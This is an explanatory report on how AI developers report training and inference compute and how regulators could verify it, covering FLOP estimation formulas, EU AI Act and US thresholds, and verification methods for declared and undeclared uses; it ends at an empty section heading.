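# Reporting and Verifying the Compute Used to Train and Run AI

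## What a compute report says and what would make it trustworthy

In compute reporting, AI developers disclose how much computation they use to build and run their models. A report may cover a single training run, giving the number of arithmetic operations and the chips that performed them, or a whole company, giving the shares of its chips that go to research, training and serving customers. Compute verification means checking these reports against evidence other than the developer's own word. Both practices rely on the fact that today's most capable models need enormous amounts of computation on specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or data.

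Lawmakers already use training compute as a measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists this rule alongside bills from California, New York and Michigan. Companies have also begun to publish figures. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of its three measures. Some researchers also want the United States and China to be able to check each other's claims about how their chips are being used, which is much harder to arrange.

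### Chips, operations and hours

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted that text, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers spread this work over thousands of chips because the largest models do not fit on one chip and would take far too long to train on it.

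*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, with eight in each server and a fast network between the servers. Its engineers split the model both between and within layers and placed the pieces on different chips. They ran several copies of this arrangement in parallel, each on different text, and synchronised the copies after every training step so that all continued from the same parameters. Because the chips exchange data constantly, a big run works best when they are close together, and Meta's cluster was in a single data-centre building.

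Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications of two numbers, that go into a model. Meta's budget for the 405-billion-parameter model was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes the two because total FLOP measures the work a customer has done over a period, while FLOP/s measures the capacity the customer has at one moment. A rule about training runs needs the total, and a rule about how much capacity a cloud company may rent out needs the speed.

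Chips never run at their advertised peak speed for long, because they wait for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of that theoretical peak that a workload achieves, and Meta reached 38 to 43%. A chip-hour is a cruder measure that counts one chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy.

A small training run shows how these quantities are related. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports a measured average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100 against a peak of 989 trillion, or 56% utilisation. Training took about 15,632 chip-hours, or five days on 128 chips. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds and by the measured speed gives roughly 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. The same calculation can be reversed for Llama 3 to estimate training time from total compute. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which Meta reports for most of its setup,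 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 26 million chip-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 chips without interruptions.

So readers can check a report that gives several of these numbers for inconsistencies, but a FLOP total alone gives them nothing to compare. The criteria of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose, reflect this. According to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a developer should report the final model's compute across all stages and how it was measured, how long the run took, the type and number of chips, and the company that supplied them. A developer that names the chip but not the quantity earns no point.

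The index requires only one significant figure for the total, though. A reported 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be anything between 3.5 and 4.5 × 10²⁵. That range is 10²⁵ FLOP wide, which equals the EU's entire threshold and is enough for more than 300 runs of the *Deep Ignorance* size. This is probably fine for a public scorecard, but it would be far too imprecise for a treaty.

### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

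In pre-training, the stage in the Llama example, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Reinforcement learning has elements of both. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and an update then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides this stage's compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Only the updates change the model, and the chips are doing inference while they generate attempts.

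A compute report can count the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as either training or inference. This choice used to matter little, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) suggests it matters more now. It accounts for one full development pipeline and puts reinforcement learning at about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. For the reasoning models in that pipeline, generating attempts took most of the reinforcement learning hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for regular company disclosures, counts those hours as internal inference, while a regulator who wants to know all the compute used to develop a model would count them as training. A developer could honestly follow either convention, and the two reports would look quite different.

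Knowing that a company has a chip also doesn't show how the company uses it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and running Claude internally. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so an outsider could not work out this split by counting the chips the company rents.

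### Why governments look at compute

A government can ask how much compute a model will use before the model is built, because a company planning a training run must know roughly how many chips it needs and for how long. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that others can verify it afterwards. Regulators could also try to govern AI through its data or algorithms, but these are easy to copy and fit on a drive. They could test its behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about, only once the model exists.

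The physical bulk of AI hardware also helps. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) compares that to about twice the consumption of New York City. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that suppliers can withhold compute and that few companies control it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

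The claim that only a few actors are involved holds for making chips and, so far, for training frontier models, but it holds less well for owning and using the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some of the compute these developers use belongs to cloud companies, so a list of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. A government that watched only the famous laboratories would miss a lot of hardware, although that hardware is spread among many owners and much of it is used for other work.

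A compute figure doesn't cover the training data, the safeguards, or who will use the model and for what. It is also only a rough guide to ability, and perhaps an increasingly rough one. A large figure is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but it can't replace the examination. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report on a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and it confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. It guessed that AI was speeding up the research. METR warned that the finding may not carry over to messier tasks, but if it is even roughly right, two models with the same FLOP count, a year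 apart, can differ greatly in ability.

### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the checking of a developer's report into two questions. The first is whether the declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are and comply with the rules. The second is whether there are any uses the developer didn't declare.

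Even a thorough answer to the first question would not settle the second. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips in one data centre and declares a run on 10,000 of them for 60 days, which is 14.4 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed Meta achieved. The verifier checks the code and data, repeats parts of the training and finds every figure exact. The other 10,000 chips also supplied 14.4 million chip-hours over those 60 days. They may have served customers, stood idle or trained a second model as large as the first, and the report on the first run would be identical in each case. If the developer also rents a building abroad that the verifier doesn't know about, even a full account of all 20,000 chips would miss any computing done there.

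Baker and colleagues therefore divide each question in two. For declared uses, the verifier must establish that the developer ran the workload it described, and separately that this workload obeys the rule, since a developer might honestly declare something forbidden. For undeclared uses, the verifier must account for all the time on known clusters and also look for clusters that nobody has disclosed. Satellite images and tip-offs can help with that search, which has little to do with repeating a calculation.

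A scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch a false account of a declared run nine times in ten but a hidden site only twice in ten, a developer who means to cheat will build the hidden site. The scheme's chance of detecting the cheating is then near two in ten, and better checks on declared runs would not raise it. But Baker and colleagues note that a developer might keep each violation small and combine them, using a little unexplained time on known chips and a little on hidden ones. To allow for this, they suggest a tighter limit on each part, such as half the overall limit. Their framework covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, and smaller violations can disappear into measurement error.

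### Who is asking, and what they can demand

The amount of checking a report needs depends on who reads it. A member of the public has almost no power to check a company's statement. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that this figure relies on best-effort labels covering one week. The estimate may well be fair, but an outside reader cannot tell whether that week was typical or whether the labels counted too much work as safety.

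Legal liability and trusted visitors can each give the public more reason to trust a compute report without giving it any access. For liability, Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to go into financial filings or another channel where false statements are punished. METR played the role of trusted visitor, but with this approach the company still controls what is released. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping competitors go faster.

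A regulator with legal powers over a domestic firm is in a much stronger position because it can demand documents, question staff and, often most usefully, obtain records from third parties. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* outlines one such arrangement. Cloud companies would report each customer's total compute twice a year, supported by billing and utilisation records, to accredited auditors or the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. To hide a run, a developer would then need its supplier's records to match its own. The regulator's powers end at the border, however, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions.

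Almost none of this works between rival states. Neither side can subpoena the other. The state may be the developer, or may help a national company hide something, so the supplier's records no longer count as independent evidence. Neither side will hand over the information that would settle the matter, such as model weights and training code. The claims that states might want to check can be very simple. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training", but even this would be hard to prove to a suspicious rival.

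Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether verification hardware good enough for states can be built. Some estimate it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Baker and colleagues are hopeful in the long run, but they expect determined states to be able to get round the technical methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their results would be less certain.

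### Fixing a statement before showing it

In all these settings, a developer does not want to reveal its training records now, and a verifier who receives them a year later wants to know that nobody has altered them in the meantime. A hash commitment deals with this problem. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The common SHA-256 function turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its SHA-256 string, or to find two files with the same string.

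The developer in the earlier example records in a file that its run used 10,000 chips for 60 days, hashes the file and sends the verifier only the 64-character hash. Months later, the verifier asks to see the file and hashes it again. If the developer has changed 10,000 to 9,000, the new hash will not match the original. The developer must also add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and keep the string secret until the file is opened. Otherwise, the verifier could guess the contents of such a short file by hashing every plausible combination of chips and days until one matched.

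The commitment proves that the file has not changed since the developer sent the hash, but not that the file was true when the developer wrote it. A developer will also not hash the records of a run that it means to hide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to solve the second problem by having the verifier do the hashing. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all the traffic going in and out of a data centre, and the developer must later produce declared workloads that correspond to it. Traffic that matches no declared workload is evidence of an undeclared one. The method works only at sites the verifier knows about, and the paper leaves hidden data centres outside its scope.

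## Choosing what must be reported, to whom and when

A hash makes later changes to a statement detectable, but legislators must first decide what the statement should cover. Laws and proposals have chosen five subjects: a model's training compute, a cluster's capacity, a customer's use of rented chips, a site's energy use and how a company divides its compute overall. A regulator would learn something different from each about the developer in the earlier example, which had 20,000 chips in one data centre and declared a 60-day run on half of them.

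### Five things a report could describe

A report on the model would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the five figures, this one is the most closely related to what the model can do. But it leaves out the other 10,000 chips, and it includes experiments and failed runs only if the counting rules require it.

A report on the cluster gives its peak speed, which is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if its 20,000 chips are H100s. The developer can report this as soon as it installs the chips, before it has a particular model in mind, and the figure includes the chips that the model report left out. But it describes only what the cluster could do. At the speed Meta achieved, the whole cluster would need about two weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and its reported capacity would be the same whether it spent those weeks training a model or answering customers' questions.

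If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company can report the developer's use from its own billing records, here 28.8 million chip-hours over the 60 days, without relying on the developer for the figure. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn that such records give only an upper bound on the size of a training run. In the example the bound would be about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the declared run. A developer that spreads its work over several cloud companies looks smaller to each of them, and one that owns its chips doesn't appear in any cloud company's records.

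Electricity use is harder to hide because a utility usually meters it. Epoch AI estimates that 15 million H100 equivalents use a little over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each, so the example site would draw at least 13 megawatts. A regulator could tell from that figure that something large is running, but not whether it is a training run, a chatbot or a weather model.

A company-wide allocation report might show that half of the compute went to training and half to customers. It is the only one of the five that puts every chip-hour into a category. However, the company defines the categories, and "training" could mean one enormous model or twenty small ones.

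The more directly a report describes the model rather than the hardware, the more a regulator can learn from it about possible danger, but the more easily the developer can leave something out. This is a good reason to ask for at least two kinds of report, because a developer that understates the compute used for its model then has to explain what the remaining chip-hours in the hardware report were for.

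### What the European Union asks for

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which means roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated text of July 2026.

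A developer must report a model that meets the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives it at most two weeks to do so, from the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must contain the information needed to show that the threshold is met, which according to the trade publication PPC Land includes the compute estimate and the method behind it. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the argument fails, the extra obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines.

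A second duty applies much more widely. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request. The required contents, listed in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as the usual sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. The documentation duty therefore begins at about a hundredth of the compute that triggers a notification.

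The annex allows a developer that doesn't know its energy use to base the energy figure on its compute. A verifier can't use an energy figure calculated this way to check the compute figure, because the two will always match. To get an independent check, the AI Office would have to ask for metered energy.

In the EU, compute determines who has extra duties, and developers must also report it. The public sees very little of this information. Officials must keep the documentation confidential, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but need not include their compute. A reader could infer that a listed model probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but not by how much.

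Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. If such a developer puts its training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it doesn't have to notify the Commission or keep the documentation that would support the figure. The Commission can still use the number of parameters, which open release makes public, as one input to an independent estimate.

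Companies that modify someone else's model have even more leeway. The guidelines treat such a company as a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On this criterion, a company could use more compute than the Act's threshold to retrain that model without taking on a provider's duties. The rule spares ordinary fine-tuning, as the European Commission intended, but the allowance grows with the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

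### When a developer knows its number

According to the Act's *Recital 112* (Mishcon de Reya), developers plan a run and allocate its compute in advance, so the two-week period can start before training does. Erben and colleagues tried to identify when in that planning the knowledge becomes firm, and they describe six moments whose timing varies between companies.

| Moment | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
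|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate size, the most compute it could use | The estimate is very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough size, amount of data, a preliminary plan | The compute estimate is still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design and settings tested in smaller runs | The method may still change |
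| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips, a working training pipeline | The regulator has little time to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed the money |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total | Prevention is no longer possible |

Erben and colleagues would have the developer notify the regulator when it commits resources to a training run. By then the developer has set aside the chips and finished its scaling experiments, which are small runs that predict how the large one will behave. It can estimate the run's compute with high confidence but has not yet used most of it. A notice at the planning stage would give the regulator months to prepare, but many plans would change or be dropped. A notice at the end of training would be accurate but too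 late to prevent anything.

At this point, they argue, a developer could tell the regulator the number and type of chips for each phase, the expected utilisation, the number format, the shortest and longest likely duration, and how it made its estimate. The regulator could then redo the arithmetic. They recommend a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. Because the first report is a forecast, a regulator shouldn't take a modest overrun as a sign of dishonesty.

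The study's table puts this moment days to two weeks before training, but its recommendation puts it three to four weeks before. The difference matters because developers have two weeks to notify. A developer that commits its chips four weeks ahead must notify at least two weeks before training starts. One that commits them three days ahead could lawfully notify on the eleventh day of training, when about a sixth of the work would be over in a 67-day run like the one calculated for Llama 3. Erben and colleagues ask the Commission to define "reasonable certainty" about crossing the threshold, and this example suggests that the Commission should also say how long before training a notice has to arrive.

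The scheme assumes that a training run has a beginning and an end. If a company updates one model continuously, there is no single day on which it commits the resources. For that case, the study suggests a notice when the company adopts a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set period. If one company continues training another's model, the notice would be due once the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. This test is much stricter than the one-third rule, which lets a company add a great deal of compute before it has any duty.

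### The American record

The United States nearly adopted a broader reporting system than Europe's, then dropped it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues describe a further provision that required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the Secretary of Commerce. The order thus covered three of the five objects.

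Its two numerical thresholds allowed a company to train a reportable model on a cluster that it did not have to report. The cluster threshold, a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, takes about 100,000 H100s at the usual 16-bit precision, and xAI's Memphis cluster was the first to reach that number, in July 2024. Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips had about a sixth of that capacity, but at its achieved speed it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the model threshold, in just under six months. A company in that position would still have had to report the model, but if it did not, the government would have had no cluster report to make it suspicious.

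In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have carried out the order by requiring quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule, removing the basis for the proposal. More recently the department has been concerned with who gets access to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an interim rule of 16 November on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres.

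States have partly filled the gap, but California and New York use compute to decide which developers or models their laws cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to include the compute figure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as saying that federal legislation she co-wrote would take over the areas covered by all three states' laws.

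Under the Californian approach, a developer works out privately whether it has crossed 10²⁶ FLOP and so has to follow the rules. This costs little and keeps commercially sensitive numbers out of public view, but it leaves outsiders with no figure to check. If a developer concludes that its model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it doesn't have to show the calculation to anyone outside the company.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte and which reached the House in July 2026. According to Saxena, it would scale a company's obligations to what its system can do. Developers of frontier models would publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce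 could order a developer to suspend work that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither summary mentions a duty to report training compute. By December Trahan was reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues report that the additions include disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. These requirements might give a regulator information about internal research that a total for training compute leaves out.

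Anthropic has shared a draft bill of its own with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it would cover companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. In this summary, too, model size helps determine who is covered, and the duties do not include reporting a compute figure.

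A third proposal bases its reporting threshold on electrical power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill under which AI data centres above 50 megawatts would report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports, apart from confidential business information. A 2024 version was voluntary and set no power threshold. The new bill counts a connected group of facilities as one, so an operator couldn't avoid reporting just by dividing a campus into several buildings.

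The bill's purpose is environmental, and relying on it to find training runs would be a mistake, because a site just below its 50-megawatt reporting line could train a model well above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At Epoch AI's global ratio of chips to power, 50 megawatts could run up to about 75,000 H100 equivalents. At Meta's speed per chip, these would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days, and half as many would take 11 weeks. Still, a yearly public list of large AI sites would give a verifier a starting point that no American law about models provides.

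As of early December 2026, none of the three federal proposals had been adopted. Whether the developer in the running example must report depends on which object a rule covers and where it sets the threshold. If the developer put its model on the European market, it would have to notify the Commission, because the model's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice the EU threshold. It would fall below every numerical American threshold, including past and proposed ones. Its model's compute is a fifth of the California and New York thresholds, its cluster has a fifth of the capacity specified in the revoked order, and its site is probably well under half of the 50 megawatts specified in the House bill.

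### What developers publish without being asked

Few developers report compute figures unless the law requires it. Erben and colleagues call reporting training compute "an unusual practice" and note that companies that do give a number often don't explain how they got it. They found that, among companies that had recently released reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

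Publishing a claim doesn't make it checkable. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers and asked whether a reader could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. About 13 claims (21%) passed. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and no access to the conditions under which the developer ran it. The percentage doesn't carry over to compute, because the claims were about performance, safety and reliability and the result depends on a scoring scheme that Chaudhury devised. But claims about compute probably have the same problems. For example, "We used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP" is ambiguous if the developer doesn't say which stages it counted, and incomplete if the developer doesn't say how it measured them.

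Meta's Llama 3 paper is a better example. Erben and colleagues recommend its sections on infrastructure and training as a guide to what a regulator should receive, although they note that it lacks a training timeline and complete information about the dataset. However, Meta published it in 2024 alongside a model that anyone could download. A company that sells access to a closed model has more to lose by explaining how it trained the model, which is probably why voluntary disclosure won't produce the figures that matter most to a regulator.

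### Whether compute is a fit trigger

All of these laws assume that training compute is a reasonable way to pick out the models that deserve attention. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker disputed this in 2024. According to Erben and colleagues, she argued that the relation between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She also argued that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification and that a fixed number will soon be out of date. In her view, the rules also ignore data quality and better training methods, and don't specify how to count compute for modern architectures.

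There is good evidence for her first point, some of it in the study in which Erben and colleagues reply to her. They cite an experiment in which extra training on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of the original compute, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. They respond that small models seem less flexible across subjects than large ones, and that such techniques still appear to build on a large amount of pre-training. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2025, but METR has since found that Anthropic's models improved faster for reasons other than training compute, which favours Hooker.

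Their main reply is that the threshold should be used to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not to mark a fixed level of ability or danger. This largely answers the complaint that the number is arbitrary, since a regulator can set it to capture only as many models as it has the staff to examine. It also explains why they advised raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the Commission could not have assessed the number at the upper end.

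As training methods improve, though, developers can reach a given ability with less compute, so a threshold that rises with the frontier would free models with that ability from scrutiny just as more people become able to build them. Erben and colleagues accept this and would rely on other rules for such models, particularly the Commission's power to designate a model regardless of its compute. But the Commission can only designate a model if it knows about it and has some idea of what it can do. The notification duty exists because the Commission might otherwise not know, and a capable model trained with compute below the threshold doesn't trigger that duty.

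They also leave out the compute that customers spend on inference, on the grounds that developers don't control it. This is reasonable for a rule about developers, but a model may solve problems in an hour that it can't solve in a minute, and a count of its training compute wouldn't show the difference.

The alternatives also have problems. A threshold in dollars would capture much the same thing as one in FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at around $7 million, but they estimate that computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so after five years the same money would buy four and a half times as many operations. Companies could also argue about whether salaries and experiments count as training costs. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only once the model exists, and a developer can build a model to do badly on a test.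 The revenue figures in Anthropic's framework keep the burden off small companies but don't measure danger.

Hooker's objections count most against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, and less against one that uses the threshold only to decide who must report. If a harmless model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer fills in some forms and may argue for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error. A lower threshold would catch some of these models but produce many more reports to read, and finding the rest depends on testing models that no compute rule has flagged.

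## Counting the operations in a training run

To apply any of these thresholds, a developer must know roughly how many operations its training run takes. Developers estimate this number either from the hardware, using the chips' speed and running time, or from the model, using its size and the amount of text it processed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

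### Estimating from chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation.

Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, released as Llama 3.1 405B, is a good example because Meta published the inputs. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's description of the model family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest version. That figure is already the product of chips and hours. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%, about the middle of the range Meta reported, the calculation is:

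30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The catalogue page also gives a total of 39.3 million hours for all three models in the family. Someone who used that total by mistake would get 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs for an outsider to know. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for most language models. A reader who knew only Meta's chip-hours could therefore estimate the run's compute at anywhere from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

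### Estimating from parameters and text

The parameter method needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token of training data. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the program works out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error depends on the signals between layers, so that it can pass the correction back through the model, and how the error depends on the parameters themselves. Each of these calculations takes another two operations per parameter, for a total of six. If a developer freezes some parameters and trains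 only the rest, the frozen ones don't need the last calculation and take four operations each.

Meta says it trained the model on over 15 trillion tokens, and a set of technical notes titled *Llama 3.1* gives the more exact figure of 15.6 trillion. So:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ parameters × 15.6 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the training budget in Meta's paper. D counts a token every time the model processes it, so a developer that trains on the same text repeatedly must multiply the text's token count by the number of passes. In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

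### Why the two results differ

The hardware estimate for Llama is 16% higher than the parameter estimate, partly because the short formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a standard design, it adds a fraction of roughly T / (12 × W) to the total, where T is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 67% for texts of 131,000. According to Erben and colleagues, only about 5% of Llama's training used the longer texts. Their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7% more than the short formula.

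A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The guidelines let developers use the short formula for such a model if its parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Llama would pass that test even with texts of 100 billion tokens, although attention would then take up nearly all the computation. This looks like a drafting slip, because the test should use the model's width instead of the parameter count. It makes little difference today, but it could matter if developers start training mainly on very long documents.

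The hardware estimate for Llama is still about 8% higher than the detailed calculation, so roughly half of the original gap remains. Hardware failures explain little of it, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered Llama's utilisation by only about 1%. Later training stages, or periods when the chips ran below 40% utilisation, could explain the rest, but Meta's published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

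Some developers also save memory by discarding some intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a formula for training time that uses 8 in place of 6, which is consistent with this full repetition. The European guidelines exclude the repeated work. That seems reasonable because the repetition doesn't improve the model, but a developer that starts from measured chip activity must subtract it correctly.

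The two methods are also less independent than they look, because developers often calculate utilisation from the speed at which a run processes tokens. When Meta trained an earlier model, LLaMA 65B, each of its A100 chips processed around 380 tokens per second. Multiplying that by six operations per parameter and 65 billion parameters gives 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 47% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* reports 49%. If a developer uses a utilisation figure calculated this way in the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result depends on the parameter count. It will then agree with the parameter method even if the parameter count is wrong.

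Across 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. However, it can't separate operations by purpose, so a rule that excludes certain activities also needs the parameter method. They propose that developers report both estimates and compare their geometric mean with the threshold, although they write "harmonic mean" in the study's annex. The choice of mean could decide a close case. For example, estimates of 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP have a geometric mean just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a harmonic mean just below it.

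### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

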